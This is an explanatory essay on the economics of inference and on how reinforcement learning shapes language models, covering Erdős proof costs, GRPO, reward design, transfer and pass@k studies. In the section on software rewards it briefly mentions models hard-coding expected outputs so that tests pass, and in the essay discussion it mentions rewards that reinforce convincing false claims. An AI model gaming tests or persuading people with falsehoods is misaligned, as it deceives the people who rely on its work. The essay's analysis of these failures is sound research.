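All the attempts together cost over $220,000. The fourteen successes in the table cost less than $4,600 in total, so about 98% of the money went on failures. Most of the failures were on problems that Astra never solved, comprising 172 attempts at 56 conjectures, with two to five attempts at each. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate. Total spending across all the attempts was about $44,000 per conjecture solved. The price of a successful run alone therefore greatly understates the cost of a solution. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, raises the same objection to a figure of $2,000 for a mathematical result from OpenAI, which left out failed attempts and the cost of developing the model.

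Epoch AI's figure of roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run is 68 attempts at $300 each. By that estimate, spending eleven times as much raised the number of conjectures solved from two to five. The true multiple is smaller, because at the prices Adamczewski and Bloom later applied, the failures in the benchmark run alone would have cost over $35,000. The comparison is only a rough guide to how inference scales, because the extra attempts didn't follow a fixed plan. Repeating attempts clearly helped on three of the five solved problems, where success was far from certain. The other 56 problems had about three failed attempts each, too few to distinguish a success rate of one in ten from zero.

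The attempts were limited mainly by money rather than by the 72-hour time limit. Successful attempts cost about $15 per hour of working time, most within a few dollars of that, so $300 lasted around 20 hours. One stream of tokens at the illustrative rates would cost only $3.60 an hour. Astra's actual prices, rereading and the agent's ability to hand work to parallel subagents could all contribute to the difference.

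Reliable verification adds to the expense of inference, because writing a proof in Lean can take vastly more work than writing it for a journal. When OpenAI's model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, its written proof was 18 pages long. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. Some of the failed attempts may have contained a correct idea that the model couldn't formalise within the budget.

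Others soon solved more of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. Without knowing how much compute those proofs took, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the jump came from longer searches and how much from a better model.

### Does the cost last?

Ord's economic argument is that inference costs recur. He estimates that in the first reasoning models, reinforcement learning added something like 1% to the cost of training, but most of the headline gains needed about 30 times as many tokens at inference. Developers already spent more on running their models than on training them. A company can spread the cost of training over more customers, but Ord notes that it must pay for the extra tokens with every use, a cost that "can't be made up in volume".

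This could delay the effects of very capable systems. Ord suggests that the first systems to match people at a given job may cost more than those people for a time. AISI's estimates make this plausible. A billion tokens for a week's work would cost $10,000 at $10 per million tokens, although the tokens in that total that the model rereads would normally be cheaper.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes how long it lasts. It argues that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year, because smaller models learn to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, models reach answers in fewer tokens, software runs them more efficiently and chips get cheaper. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

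The main example is FrontierMath, on which o4-mini at high effort used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to reach roughly 27% accuracy. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. (These are presumably totals for the whole set of problems.) Token use fell almost ninefold, but each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold per year, which is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

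Epoch AI acknowledges that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be brittle and to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, which may exaggerate the trend. It says there may also be a minimum size below which a model can't do general agent work. It also concedes that its own earlier figures on falling prices aren't ideal evidence, because they leave out reasoning models and tasks where longer outputs are valuable.

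Ord and Epoch AI disagree less than they seem to, because Ord is describing the newest capabilities and Epoch AI is describing old ones. A firm that needs the same contracts checked every year should see its bill fall sharply, but a laboratory that always wants the hardest result within reach may never see such a drop. If each year's hardest tasks would take ten times as much inference with the previous year's methods, and those methods get five to ten times cheaper, the cost at the frontier stays flat or as much as doubles. Settling the question would require measuring how fast demands at the frontier grow, which neither source does.

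Falling prices don't necessarily shorten the wait. At 100 tokens a second, a model takes 11.6 days to generate 100 million tokens, even on a cheaper chip. The wait falls only if the model needs fewer steps, runs faster or does more of the work in parallel.

The stock of chips sets another limit. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, dated November 2026, finds that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for compute capacity as a whole. If agentic capacity kept growing at that pace and the number of tasks stayed the same, every task could get ten times as much inference after about a year and a half. A thousand times as much would take about four and a half years, though a few users can have that increase now.

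### Turning inference into training data

A developer can spread the cost of inference over many users by paying for a long search once and training the next model on the results. Ord calls this inference during training, as opposed to inference at deployment, and mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on data from many runs of o1.

For example, suppose a model needs 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each to solve a typical problem of some kind. At $10 per million tokens, each problem costs $10, and searching on 100,000 of them costs $1 million. If training on the solutions taught the model to solve similar problems in one attempt, each later use would cost 10 cents instead of $10, and the search would pay for itself after about 100,000 uses, not counting the cost of training. Snell and colleagues add that inference compares well with pre-training in this setting, because the developer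 needs far fewer inference tokens than it would to serve the public.

AlphaZero relies entirely on this principle. As Jones describes it, tree search finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The program plays against itself using the search and trains the network on those games, so the network learns to choose moves more like those the search found. The next search then starts from a better network. Repeating this takes the program from random moves to superhuman play without training on any human games.

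The quality of the results depends on the method of choosing them. In Hex, the rules determine the winner without error and with almost no computation. When a language model makes 100 attempts at a problem, most are wrong, and the developer has to decide which to train on. In the earlier example, where only 1% of attempts are right and the verifier accepts 2% of the wrong ones, about two thirds of the training solutions would be wrong. A bad training example can do more harm than a bad answer at deployment, which misleads one user, because it can affect every later answer, including the model's judgements of its own work.

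Snell and colleagues first trained a step-scoring model on a public set of human-labelled solutions, and found that just choosing the best-scoring of several attempts was enough to exploit its mistakes. They suspected this happened because the labels were for GPT-4's solutions, while their attempts came from a different model. They replaced the human labels with estimates of how often their own model reached the right answer from each step. Making these estimates required problems with known answers.

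Snell and colleagues trained a model to revise its own answers. Its training examples all began with wrong answers, so it learned to change the previous answer, and it turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones. They therefore had to use a vote or a verifier to select correct answers from the middle of the sequence.

Some of what a search achieves may also be impossible to compress into fewer tokens. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that hard tasks often need more steps, and that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to fit many more steps into the computation for a single token. Training a model on long solutions may make it more reliable at writing them, but it may still need long solutions to solve hard tasks.

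A search that finds nothing leaves little to train on. The 172 failed attempts at Erdős problems made up most of the runs, and none proved or disproved its conjecture. Lean could still have confirmed intermediate results if the model had stated any, but a person or program would then have to judge which were worth learning from.

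## Why does reinforcement learning improve only what can be rewarded?

Reinforcement learning works by comparing attempts, so a search that finds nothing leaves little to train on. When every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing, as the formula behind the weight updates shows.

### The policy gradient

Let π_θ(y|x) be the probability that a model with weights θ responds to prompt x with attempt y, and let R(y) be the reward for that attempt. Training tries to raise the average reward, J(θ). Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, give the standard formula for the direction in which to change the weights, which is called the policy gradient:

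$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(y) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The sum runs over the tokens of the attempt, where y_t is token number t and y_{<t} is the tokens before it. 𝔼 is the average over prompts and attempts, and ∇_θ is the direction of weight change that raises a quantity fastest. The model makes an attempt, and for each token the algorithm computes the weight change that would make that token more probable at that point. It multiplies these changes by the reward, averages over many attempts and moves the weights a small step in the resulting direction.

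Every token in an attempt gets the same multiplier. If a chain of thought contains a mistake that the model later corrects, a correct final answer makes both the mistake and the correction more probable. Helpful tokens stand out only over many attempts, because they appear more often in the successful ones. The model also generates the attempts itself, so training can't directly reinforce an approach that the model never tries.

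R can be any number from any source, such as a game result or a stopwatch reading. But suppose that every attempt gets the same reward, c. The probabilities of all possible attempts add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so they can't all rise, and the changes cancel out on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[c\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = c\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = c\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

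Only differences in reward matter, so the algorithm can subtract a constant, called a baseline, from every reward without changing the average direction of the update. A good baseline makes the estimate of that direction less noisy. Attempts that score below the baseline become less probable, even if the lowest possible reward is zero.

### Scoring each attempt against its group

An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the reward and uses its prediction as the baseline. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that simpler methods do without this network, which saves memory and therefore chips. One of them is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train R1. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt's reward r_i becomes an advantage:

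$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

G is the group size and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. The advantage replaces R(y) in the policy gradient. In an exercise from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is about +3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect.

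If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all 16 succeed. (The standard deviation is also zero, so the software adds a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) With a success rate of 0.001, the chance that a group carries no signal is

$$0.999^{16} + 0.001^{16} \approx 98.4\%$$

Only about one group in 63 contains both a success and a failure, so the model makes about 1,000 attempts for each group it can learn from. If each attempt uses 10,000 tokens at $10 per million tokens, that costs about $100 per useful group. The software can skip the weight update for the other groups, but the developer still pays for their attempts.

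### What a usable reward needs

A reward therefore has to meet five conditions.

- **It separates better attempts from worse ones.** It needn't be exact every time, because random errors average out, but they increase the number of attempts needed.
- **It is affordable over very many attempts.** Even a small academic run by Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, scored about 61,000. An expert who took ten minutes over each would need more than 10,000 hours.
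- **It arrives soon.** The attempts come in batches, and the model that writes each batch has already learned from the one before. Yin and colleagues got through 60 batches in about three hours. Reusing old attempts doesn't work well either. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, describes reinforcement learning on language models as highly sensitive to attempts from an outdated version of the model.
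- **The model reaches it sometimes.** *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards are especially scarce when a model has not met a domain or style of reasoning before. Developers can first train the model on similar material until it occasionally succeeds.
- **It tracks the real goal.** The formula contains R and nothing else about what the developer wants. Unlike random errors, a consistent error doesn't average out, and training makes the attempts that benefit from it more common.

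The AI researcher Jason Wei gives a similar list in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He defines a verifiable task as one where everyone can agree which solutions are good. Checking a solution must also take only seconds, many solutions must be checkable at once, and the results must correlate closely with quality. Ideally, the checks also rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Wei predicts that AI will solve every solvable problem with all these properties within a few years.

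Wei cites as evidence that most AI benchmarks were easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also points out that a benchmark without quick, objective checks would be unlikely to become popular. Benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-verify tasks, so we can't use them to measure how much slower progress on such tasks has been. "Proportional" is also a figure of speech, since nobody has a unit for verifiability. More practically, Wei notes that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests.

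### Four tasks

The table applies the five conditions to a proof in Lean or another formal language, a software fix with tests, a persuasive essay, and a business decision whose results take five years to appear.

| Condition | Formal proof | Software fix | Persuasive essay | Business decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates better from worse | Valid from invalid | Passing from failing, perhaps with partial credit | Only with many readers | Poorly, because luck plays a large part |
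| Affordable | Yes | Usually | Not with human readers | No |
| Arrives soon | Yes | Yes | Within days | After five years |
| Reached sometimes | Depends on the theorem | Depends on the bug | Yes | Yes |
| Tracks the real goal | Yes, if the formal statement is right | As far as the tests go | Tracks persuasion but not truth | Fairly well |

In formal mathematics, a proof checker can reward far more proofs than mathematicians could grade. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. The difficulty is earning any reward, because a proof with one small gap scores zero, the same as nonsense.

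Tests for a software fix run quickly, and counting the tests passed can give partial credit, but tests are easier to fool than a proof checker. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) mentions hard-coding, where a program contains the expected outputs instead of computing them, and argues that a failed test doesn't show where or why the program went wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says automatically checked rewards fail only when an incorrect solution passes. The programs that passed HumanEval's original tests but failed the extended ones show that this is a large problem for code.

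A developer can measure how persuasive an essay is by asking readers for their opinion before and after they read it. But if one essay changes the minds of 12% of readers and another 10%, the developer can't tell which is better from a handful of readers. With 100 readers per essay, a run the size of Yin and colleagues' would take six million readings, or $3 million at 50 cents each. The reward would also reinforce false claims that convince people, and Wei notes that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

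For the business decision, sixty batches at five years each would take 300 years. The company also can't return to the same starting point in the same market to try 16 different choices. Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability* (2025), lists this as a separate condition, that an environment must be "resettable" for a model to practise in it. Next quarter's sales could be measured sooner than five-year profits, but a company can raise them with discounts that hurt it later. A simulated market would be fast and resettable, but the model would learn whatever works in the simulator, which may not work in a real market.

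### Rewards from consequences

Silver and Sutton, who helped found modern reinforcement learning, are more optimistic about tasks like the last two. They object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert scores an answer before anyone has acted on it, because an agent that learns from such scores can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They prefer what they call grounded rewards, which measure consequences such as profit, exam results, energy use or a person's resting heart rate. A human opinion can also be grounded if the person has experienced the result, for example by eating a cake before rating it.

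An agent that optimises a single number could ignore everything else its user wants. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal, and adapts when the user says they are dissatisfied. If the user wants to learn Spanish, for example, the network might use Spanish exam results.

These signals often track the goal better than an expert's first impression. They do less well on the other conditions. Some are slow, since a cake takes an hour to bake and a Spanish course takes months. Silver and Sutton also suggest rewarding a climate-science agent by measured carbon dioxide, but one agent's experiment would change the atmosphere far too little to detect. They propose that agents learn to predict the consequences of their actions, which would shorten the wait but make the result depend on the predictions. They acknowledge that reinforcement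 learning had its earlier successes in simulators with precisely defined rewards, and that those methods did not carry over to open-ended problems. They make a good case that the world is full of possible rewards, but they don't show that training on the slow ones works.

### How much information a reward carries

Even a perfect reward may provide very little information. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for Oxford AIGI, Ord compares how much information a model can get from reinforcement learning and from pre-training. He measures this in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

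In pre-training, the model learns the actual next token at every position. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but a model that already predicts text well gains less from each token. Ord estimates the gain at about 3 bits per token for most of training. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit per attempt, and DeepSeek-R1's attempts at AIME problems took about 12,000 tokens. That is less than 0.0001 bits per token, or at least 30,000 times less than in pre-training. For long software tasks, Ord guesses at a million output tokens per attempt, which lowers the information per token by another factor of 100. Overall, he estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per token than pre-training.

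The full bit is available only at a success rate of 50%. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) uses the standard formula for the average information in a yes-or-no outcome with success rate p:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Success rate | Most information per attempt (bits) | Groups of 16 with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 98.4% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 85% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 19% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.003% |
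| 99% | 0.08 | 85% |

At a 1% success rate, nearly every attempt fails, and the model learns little from a failure that was expected. Training therefore works best on problems of medium difficulty, and the developer has to supply harder ones as the model improves. Self-play does this automatically in games like Go, because an equally strong opponent keeps the success rate near 50%. Patel adds that better pre-training and longer reasoning both make each reward more informative by raising the success rate.

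Patel compares H(p) with −log₂ p, the information in being shown a right answer to which the model gave probability p. At p = 1%, that is 6.6 bits, about 80 times the 0.08 bits given by H(p). But −log₂ p measures the surprise after the unlikely answer turns out to be right, while H(p) is an average over what the model expects. The formulas therefore give different values even when a question has only two possible answers, where the two kinds of training should be equally informative because being told "wrong" reveals the right answer. Pre-training still provides far more information when there are many possible answers, but p alone doesn't determine how much more.

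### Few bits, but useful ones

Millidge observes that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains within ten weight updates, which would be close to impossible in pre-training. This is surprising because the numbers above imply that reinforcement learning should hardly work.

His explanation is that pre-training provides many bits, but most of them concern the exact wording of web pages, while the bit from a reward concerns success at the task. Patel agrees that bits from rewards are more valuable. Ord had allowed that they might be, giving the wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board as an example of information with little value.

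Experiments support the idea that a few bits can be enough. Hernandez (2025) relays an estimate by John Schulman, of the AI company Thinking Machines, that 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems provide at most 320,000 bits. A small change to the model should then be enough to hold what it learns, and Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that it is. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. For reinforcement learning, even very small add-ons did as well as training the whole model.

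Morris and colleagues took this to an extreme by training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Training them with GRPO on grade-school word problems from GSM8K raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91%. When the same 13 numbers were trained to imitate written solutions instead, accuracy reached only 83%. The 15-point gain may overstate the benefit, because a second table in their paper lists the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K. That table also includes harder tests, and training 13 numbers raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all 7.6 billion weights were trained.

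About two thirds of the improvement fitted into 208 bits, so the model must already have been able to do most of the necessary mathematics. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pre-training. Millidge likewise concludes from the information argument that reinforcement learning can make a small, precise change to a strong model but couldn't teach a model language from scratch.

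Millidge is less convincing on why training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation gives a signal at every token. He says the extra signals drown out the useful one. But the model wrote those tokens itself, so they contain little it didn't already know. As Morris and colleagues put it, the useful information lies entirely in the reward. Imitation also ignores failed attempts, while GRPO uses them to make similar attempts less likely, and that alone might explain the difference.

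### Denser signals

Another reply to Ord is to get more information out of each attempt, most simply by giving partial credit. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) chose problems with continuous rewards, such as the inverse of a program's running time, so two working programs rarely tie. Ord thinks partial credit helps but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from such a score.

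Other methods score individual tokens. In on-policy distillation, the model writes an attempt and a teacher model supplies its probability for each token. In *SRPO* (2026), the teacher is the same model with access to a reflection on the problem. *SRPO* argues that, with this scoring, the information per attempt grows with the attempt's length. It reports that distillation methods match ordinary reinforcement learning with 10 to 100 times fewer weight updates.

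Counting tokens exaggerates the benefit of a dense signal. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that two positions in an attempt can require nearly the same weight change, while other changes reflect quirks of a single attempt. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) trains on only two tokens per attempt, few enough for the researchers to read them all. Most of the tokens with the heaviest penalties from the teacher were correct but differed from what the teacher would have written, and only a small fraction were mathematical errors. A dense signal can thus consist largely of the teacher's preferences. It also requires a teacher with knowledge the student lacks, and such a teacher may not exist for a problem that nobody can solve or check.

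A reward doesn't always need a teacher or an answer key. *RLP* (2025) has a model write a short thought before predicting the next token of ordinary text, and rewards the thought by how much it improves the prediction:

$$r(c_t) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c_t) - \log \bar{p}_\phi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here c_t is the thought, x_t is the token that comes next, and p̄_φ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without thinking. If the thought raises the probability of the right token from 10% to 40%, the reward is log 4, or two bits. This reward meets nearly all the conditions on any text, including essays and business histories. It is weakest on the last condition, because predicting how an essay continues is a different goal from writing a good one.

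### Does the improvement carry over?

The strong version of the claim is that reinforcement learning improves a model only at the tasks it is rewarded for. The weak version is that the model can also improve at other tasks, but only by transfer from rewarded ones. Karpathy holds something close to the weak version. He thinks AI improves at unverifiable tasks only through generalisation, with "fingers crossed", or through weaker means such as imitation.

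Yin and colleagues tested transfer directly by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. They trained one copy on competition mathematics, using a program to check its answers, and another on open-ended requests, using a reward model trained on human preferences. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a language model judges the trained model's responses to be better than those of an older model.

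| Benchmark | Before training | Mathematics, checked answers | Chat, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 43.4% | 43.4% | 49.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Arena-Hard | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

These results contradict the strong form. Training on mathematics raised the programming score by 24 points, although the training problems included almost no programming. It also made the model much better at conversation. Some of that gain could come from learning to give a complete, orderly answer, which a base model often fails to do. But imitating 5,000 example conversations lowered both conversation scores.

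The transfer was uneven, however. Training on mathematics didn't improve the science score at all, and conversation scores stayed far below those achieved by rewarding conversation directly. General-Reasoner-4B, a 2025 model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, drawn from many subjects, did better at science but scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval. When Yin and colleagues kept a set of multi-subject questions but replaced the answer checker with the reward model, the AlpacaEval score rose from 35.1% to 47.8%, and the mathematics scores hardly changed. The model trained on chat, without any answer key, did almost as well at mathematics as the one trained on mathematics. A reward from outside mathematics can evidently improve mathematics, perhaps because people tend to prefer correct answers and the reward model reflects that preference.

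*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained separate models on mathematics, code, database queries and general reasoning, then tested each on the other three fields. Nine of the twelve combinations improved on the base model. Training on mathematics helped most, with a gain of up to 25.9 points in general reasoning. Mathematics was also the hardest field to improve by training on other fields, and the database model scored 4 points below the base model on it. These figures are based on statistical lower bounds on accuracy, not measured scores. All four fields have checkable answers, so the study shows transfer only among checkable tasks.

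Ord expects transfer to weaken as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, though he presents this as a hypothesis. DeepMind's early game-playing systems usually found a second Atari game harder to learn after training on the first, and its champion Go program couldn't have beaten a child at tic-tac-toe. Pre-training, by contrast, improved thousands of skills that nobody had targeted. The results from Yin and colleagues count against a simple version of Ord's hypothesis. But the Atari and Go systems had no broad pre-training to build on, and Yin and colleagues trained small models for only a few hours, so neither group closely resembles a frontier model after months of reinforcement learning.

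Patel suggests a reason transfer might fall short. A model could solve a contest problem by matching it to a familiar trick or by thinking through how to approach it. Both earn the same reward, but the model tries the trick far more often, so training strengthens the trick and the more general method becomes even rarer. He thinks this could explain why models that excel in programming contests still leave foreseeable bugs in real projects. To test this, researchers would have to score good judgement on long projects, which is hard for the same reasons that rewarding it is hard.

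## Does reinforcement learning create new abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

Patel suspects that training strengthens a familiar trick and makes a more general method even rarer. If so, a trained model should solve more problems on its first attempt but fewer within a thousand attempts. Researchers test this by comparing the same model's coverage (pass@k) before and after reinforcement learning. If the trained model leads at one attempt but the base model catches up or overtakes it at large k, training has mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. Training has probably done more than that if the trained model keeps a clear lead at every k that is practical to test.

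### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

Suppose a benchmark has two problems. Problem A can be solved with algebra, but problem B can be solved only by listing cases one by one. The base model solves A on 20% of attempts and B on 1%. Most successful attempts in training use algebra, so the model learns to use algebra, even on B. After training, it solves A on 90% of attempts and B on 0.01%.

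| Attempts per problem | Coverage, base model | Coverage, trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 49% | 50% |
| 100 | 82% | 50% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 55% |

The base model starts to outperform the trained model once each is allowed eleven attempts. The trained model is still the better choice when only one attempt is possible, because it is right four times as often.

However, coverage would not change if a model lost the ability to solve problem B but learned to solve a new problem C. It therefore helps to compare the lists of solved problems as well as the curves.

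### The crossover experiment

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this comparison on Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and on Llama-3.1-8B. Other groups had trained versions of these models on mathematics problems with known answers. The tests ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024, and each model made 128 attempts per problem on most sets and 1,024 on AIME.

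The trained models did better when given one attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then went ahead. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on mathematics with images gave similar results, although the starting models in those tests had already learned to follow instructions.

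The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one block of LiveCodeBench programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-weight model themselves on 2,000 competition problems, then tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

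| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps brought most of the gain on new problems and hardly changed coverage. The next 300 steps raised single-attempt accuracy by only 3 points and lowered coverage by over 4 points, while accuracy on the training problems kept climbing. Each step used 128 problems, so by the end the model had practised on each of the 2,000 training problems about 29 times. Some of the loss of coverage therefore looks like overfitting to a small training set, which a developer could reduce by using more problems.

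The crossover isn't universal either. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and one, Reinforce++, finished slightly above the base model at 256 attempts on all three problem sets. Its lead was at most 0.6 points, so the result is better described as no change than as an expansion of ability.

By contrast, distillation raised coverage well above the base model's at every k when a 7-billion-weight Qwen model learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. A network of that size evidently had room for more ability, and comparing coverage could detect the gain.

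### Guesses, short runs and huge numbers of attempts

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of being right at least once, so luck could inflate coverage at large k and favour the base model, whose answers vary more. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the GSM8K problems that each model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The same check on AIME covered only a handful of problems, with valid solutions for 5 of 6 from the base model and 4 of 6 from the trained model.

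Judging validity isn't always simple. One base-model solution that the paper prints as correct uses the right method and reaches the right answer, 73, despite two arithmetic errors that cancel out. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later treats 437 + 468 as 805 instead of 905. The programming results are better evidence because luck affects them much less.

A second objection is that the training runs were too short. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would beat the base model. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that it can. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), prolonged training in *ProRL* made some problems solvable that the base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. Extra steps alone don't guarantee this, since coverage fell as training went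 on in the table above. The choice of training problems presumably matters as much as the length of training.

The third objection concerns what "already within reach" means. If it allowed unlimited attempts, the base model would solve everything and no training could add an ability. Yue and colleagues accept this but argue that 128 to 1,024 attempts were enough. Their answer is reasonable for competition problems, but it doesn't apply to long tasks.

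Suppose a software task takes 200 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about once in 1.4 billion attempts. Even at ten cents an attempt, a success would cost about $140 million. If training raises the success rate per step to 99.5%, the model completes the task on 37% of attempts. Training has only made each step more reliable, but for practical purposes the model has gained a new ability.

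Epoch AI says that in real systems too, reinforcement learning has made possible tasks that earlier models couldn't do with any amount of inference. Its examples include many of the tasks used by METR, an organisation that rates models by how long a person would take to do the tasks they can complete. Epoch AI attributes much of this to models learning to make good use of longer outputs. It gives no coverage curves for the models before training, so we can't tell how rarely they succeeded beforehand. But Yue and colleagues tested only tasks where the model answers once, and they name repeated interaction with an environment as a possible way past the limit they found.

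### Gains from random rewards

Accuracy can rise even when the rewards carry no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and assigned the rewards at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards depended on correct answers.

Random rewards should cancel out on average. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from them to clipping, a limit in GRPO on how far one batch can push a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in each direction, GRPO stops pushing a token with a probability of 10% once it reaches 12% or 8%. For a token at 90%, it stops pushing down at 72%, but the upper limit would be 108%, so clipping never limits the upward pushes. As a result, the model drifts towards what it already tends to write.

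Training with random rewards happened to help Qwen2.5-Math. The model often wrote its reasoning as computer code, without running the code, and those solutions tended to be more accurate. Random rewards increased the share of solutions written this way from 65% to over 90%. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from random rewards.

Other researchers dispute the explanation. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when shown 60% of each problem's text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. This suggests that Qwen had seen many of the problems in pre-training. If so, reinforcement learning might only have made the answers easier to recall. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group argues that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that some non-Qwen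 models also improve. According to the review, the question is still open.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, report starting scores below those that standard evaluations give for the same models. A better prompt might therefore produce part of the gain without any training. This objection is also relevant to the crossover experiment, in which Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples and found that, without them, the models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers. In their own training run, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 34.5% to 74.4% in 150 steps, probably in part because the model learned to answer in the expected form.

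*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to measure how much ability a model already had. Such rewards teach the model nothing about correctness, so any improvement they produce indicates existing ability. In one experiment, the training prompts were strings of random tokens, and the outcome depended sharply on whether they were accompanied by an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. *Spurious Rewards* likewise recommends a run with random rewards as a routine control. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of any improvement in a Qwen model, including the transfer from mathematics to programming that Yin and colleagues found, is new ability.

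### Experiments with known pre-training

Nobody outside the developer knows exactly what was in an ordinary model's pre-training data, so a solution that looks new may have been memorized. Some researchers have therefore trained small models from scratch on artificial tasks, where they control all of the training data.

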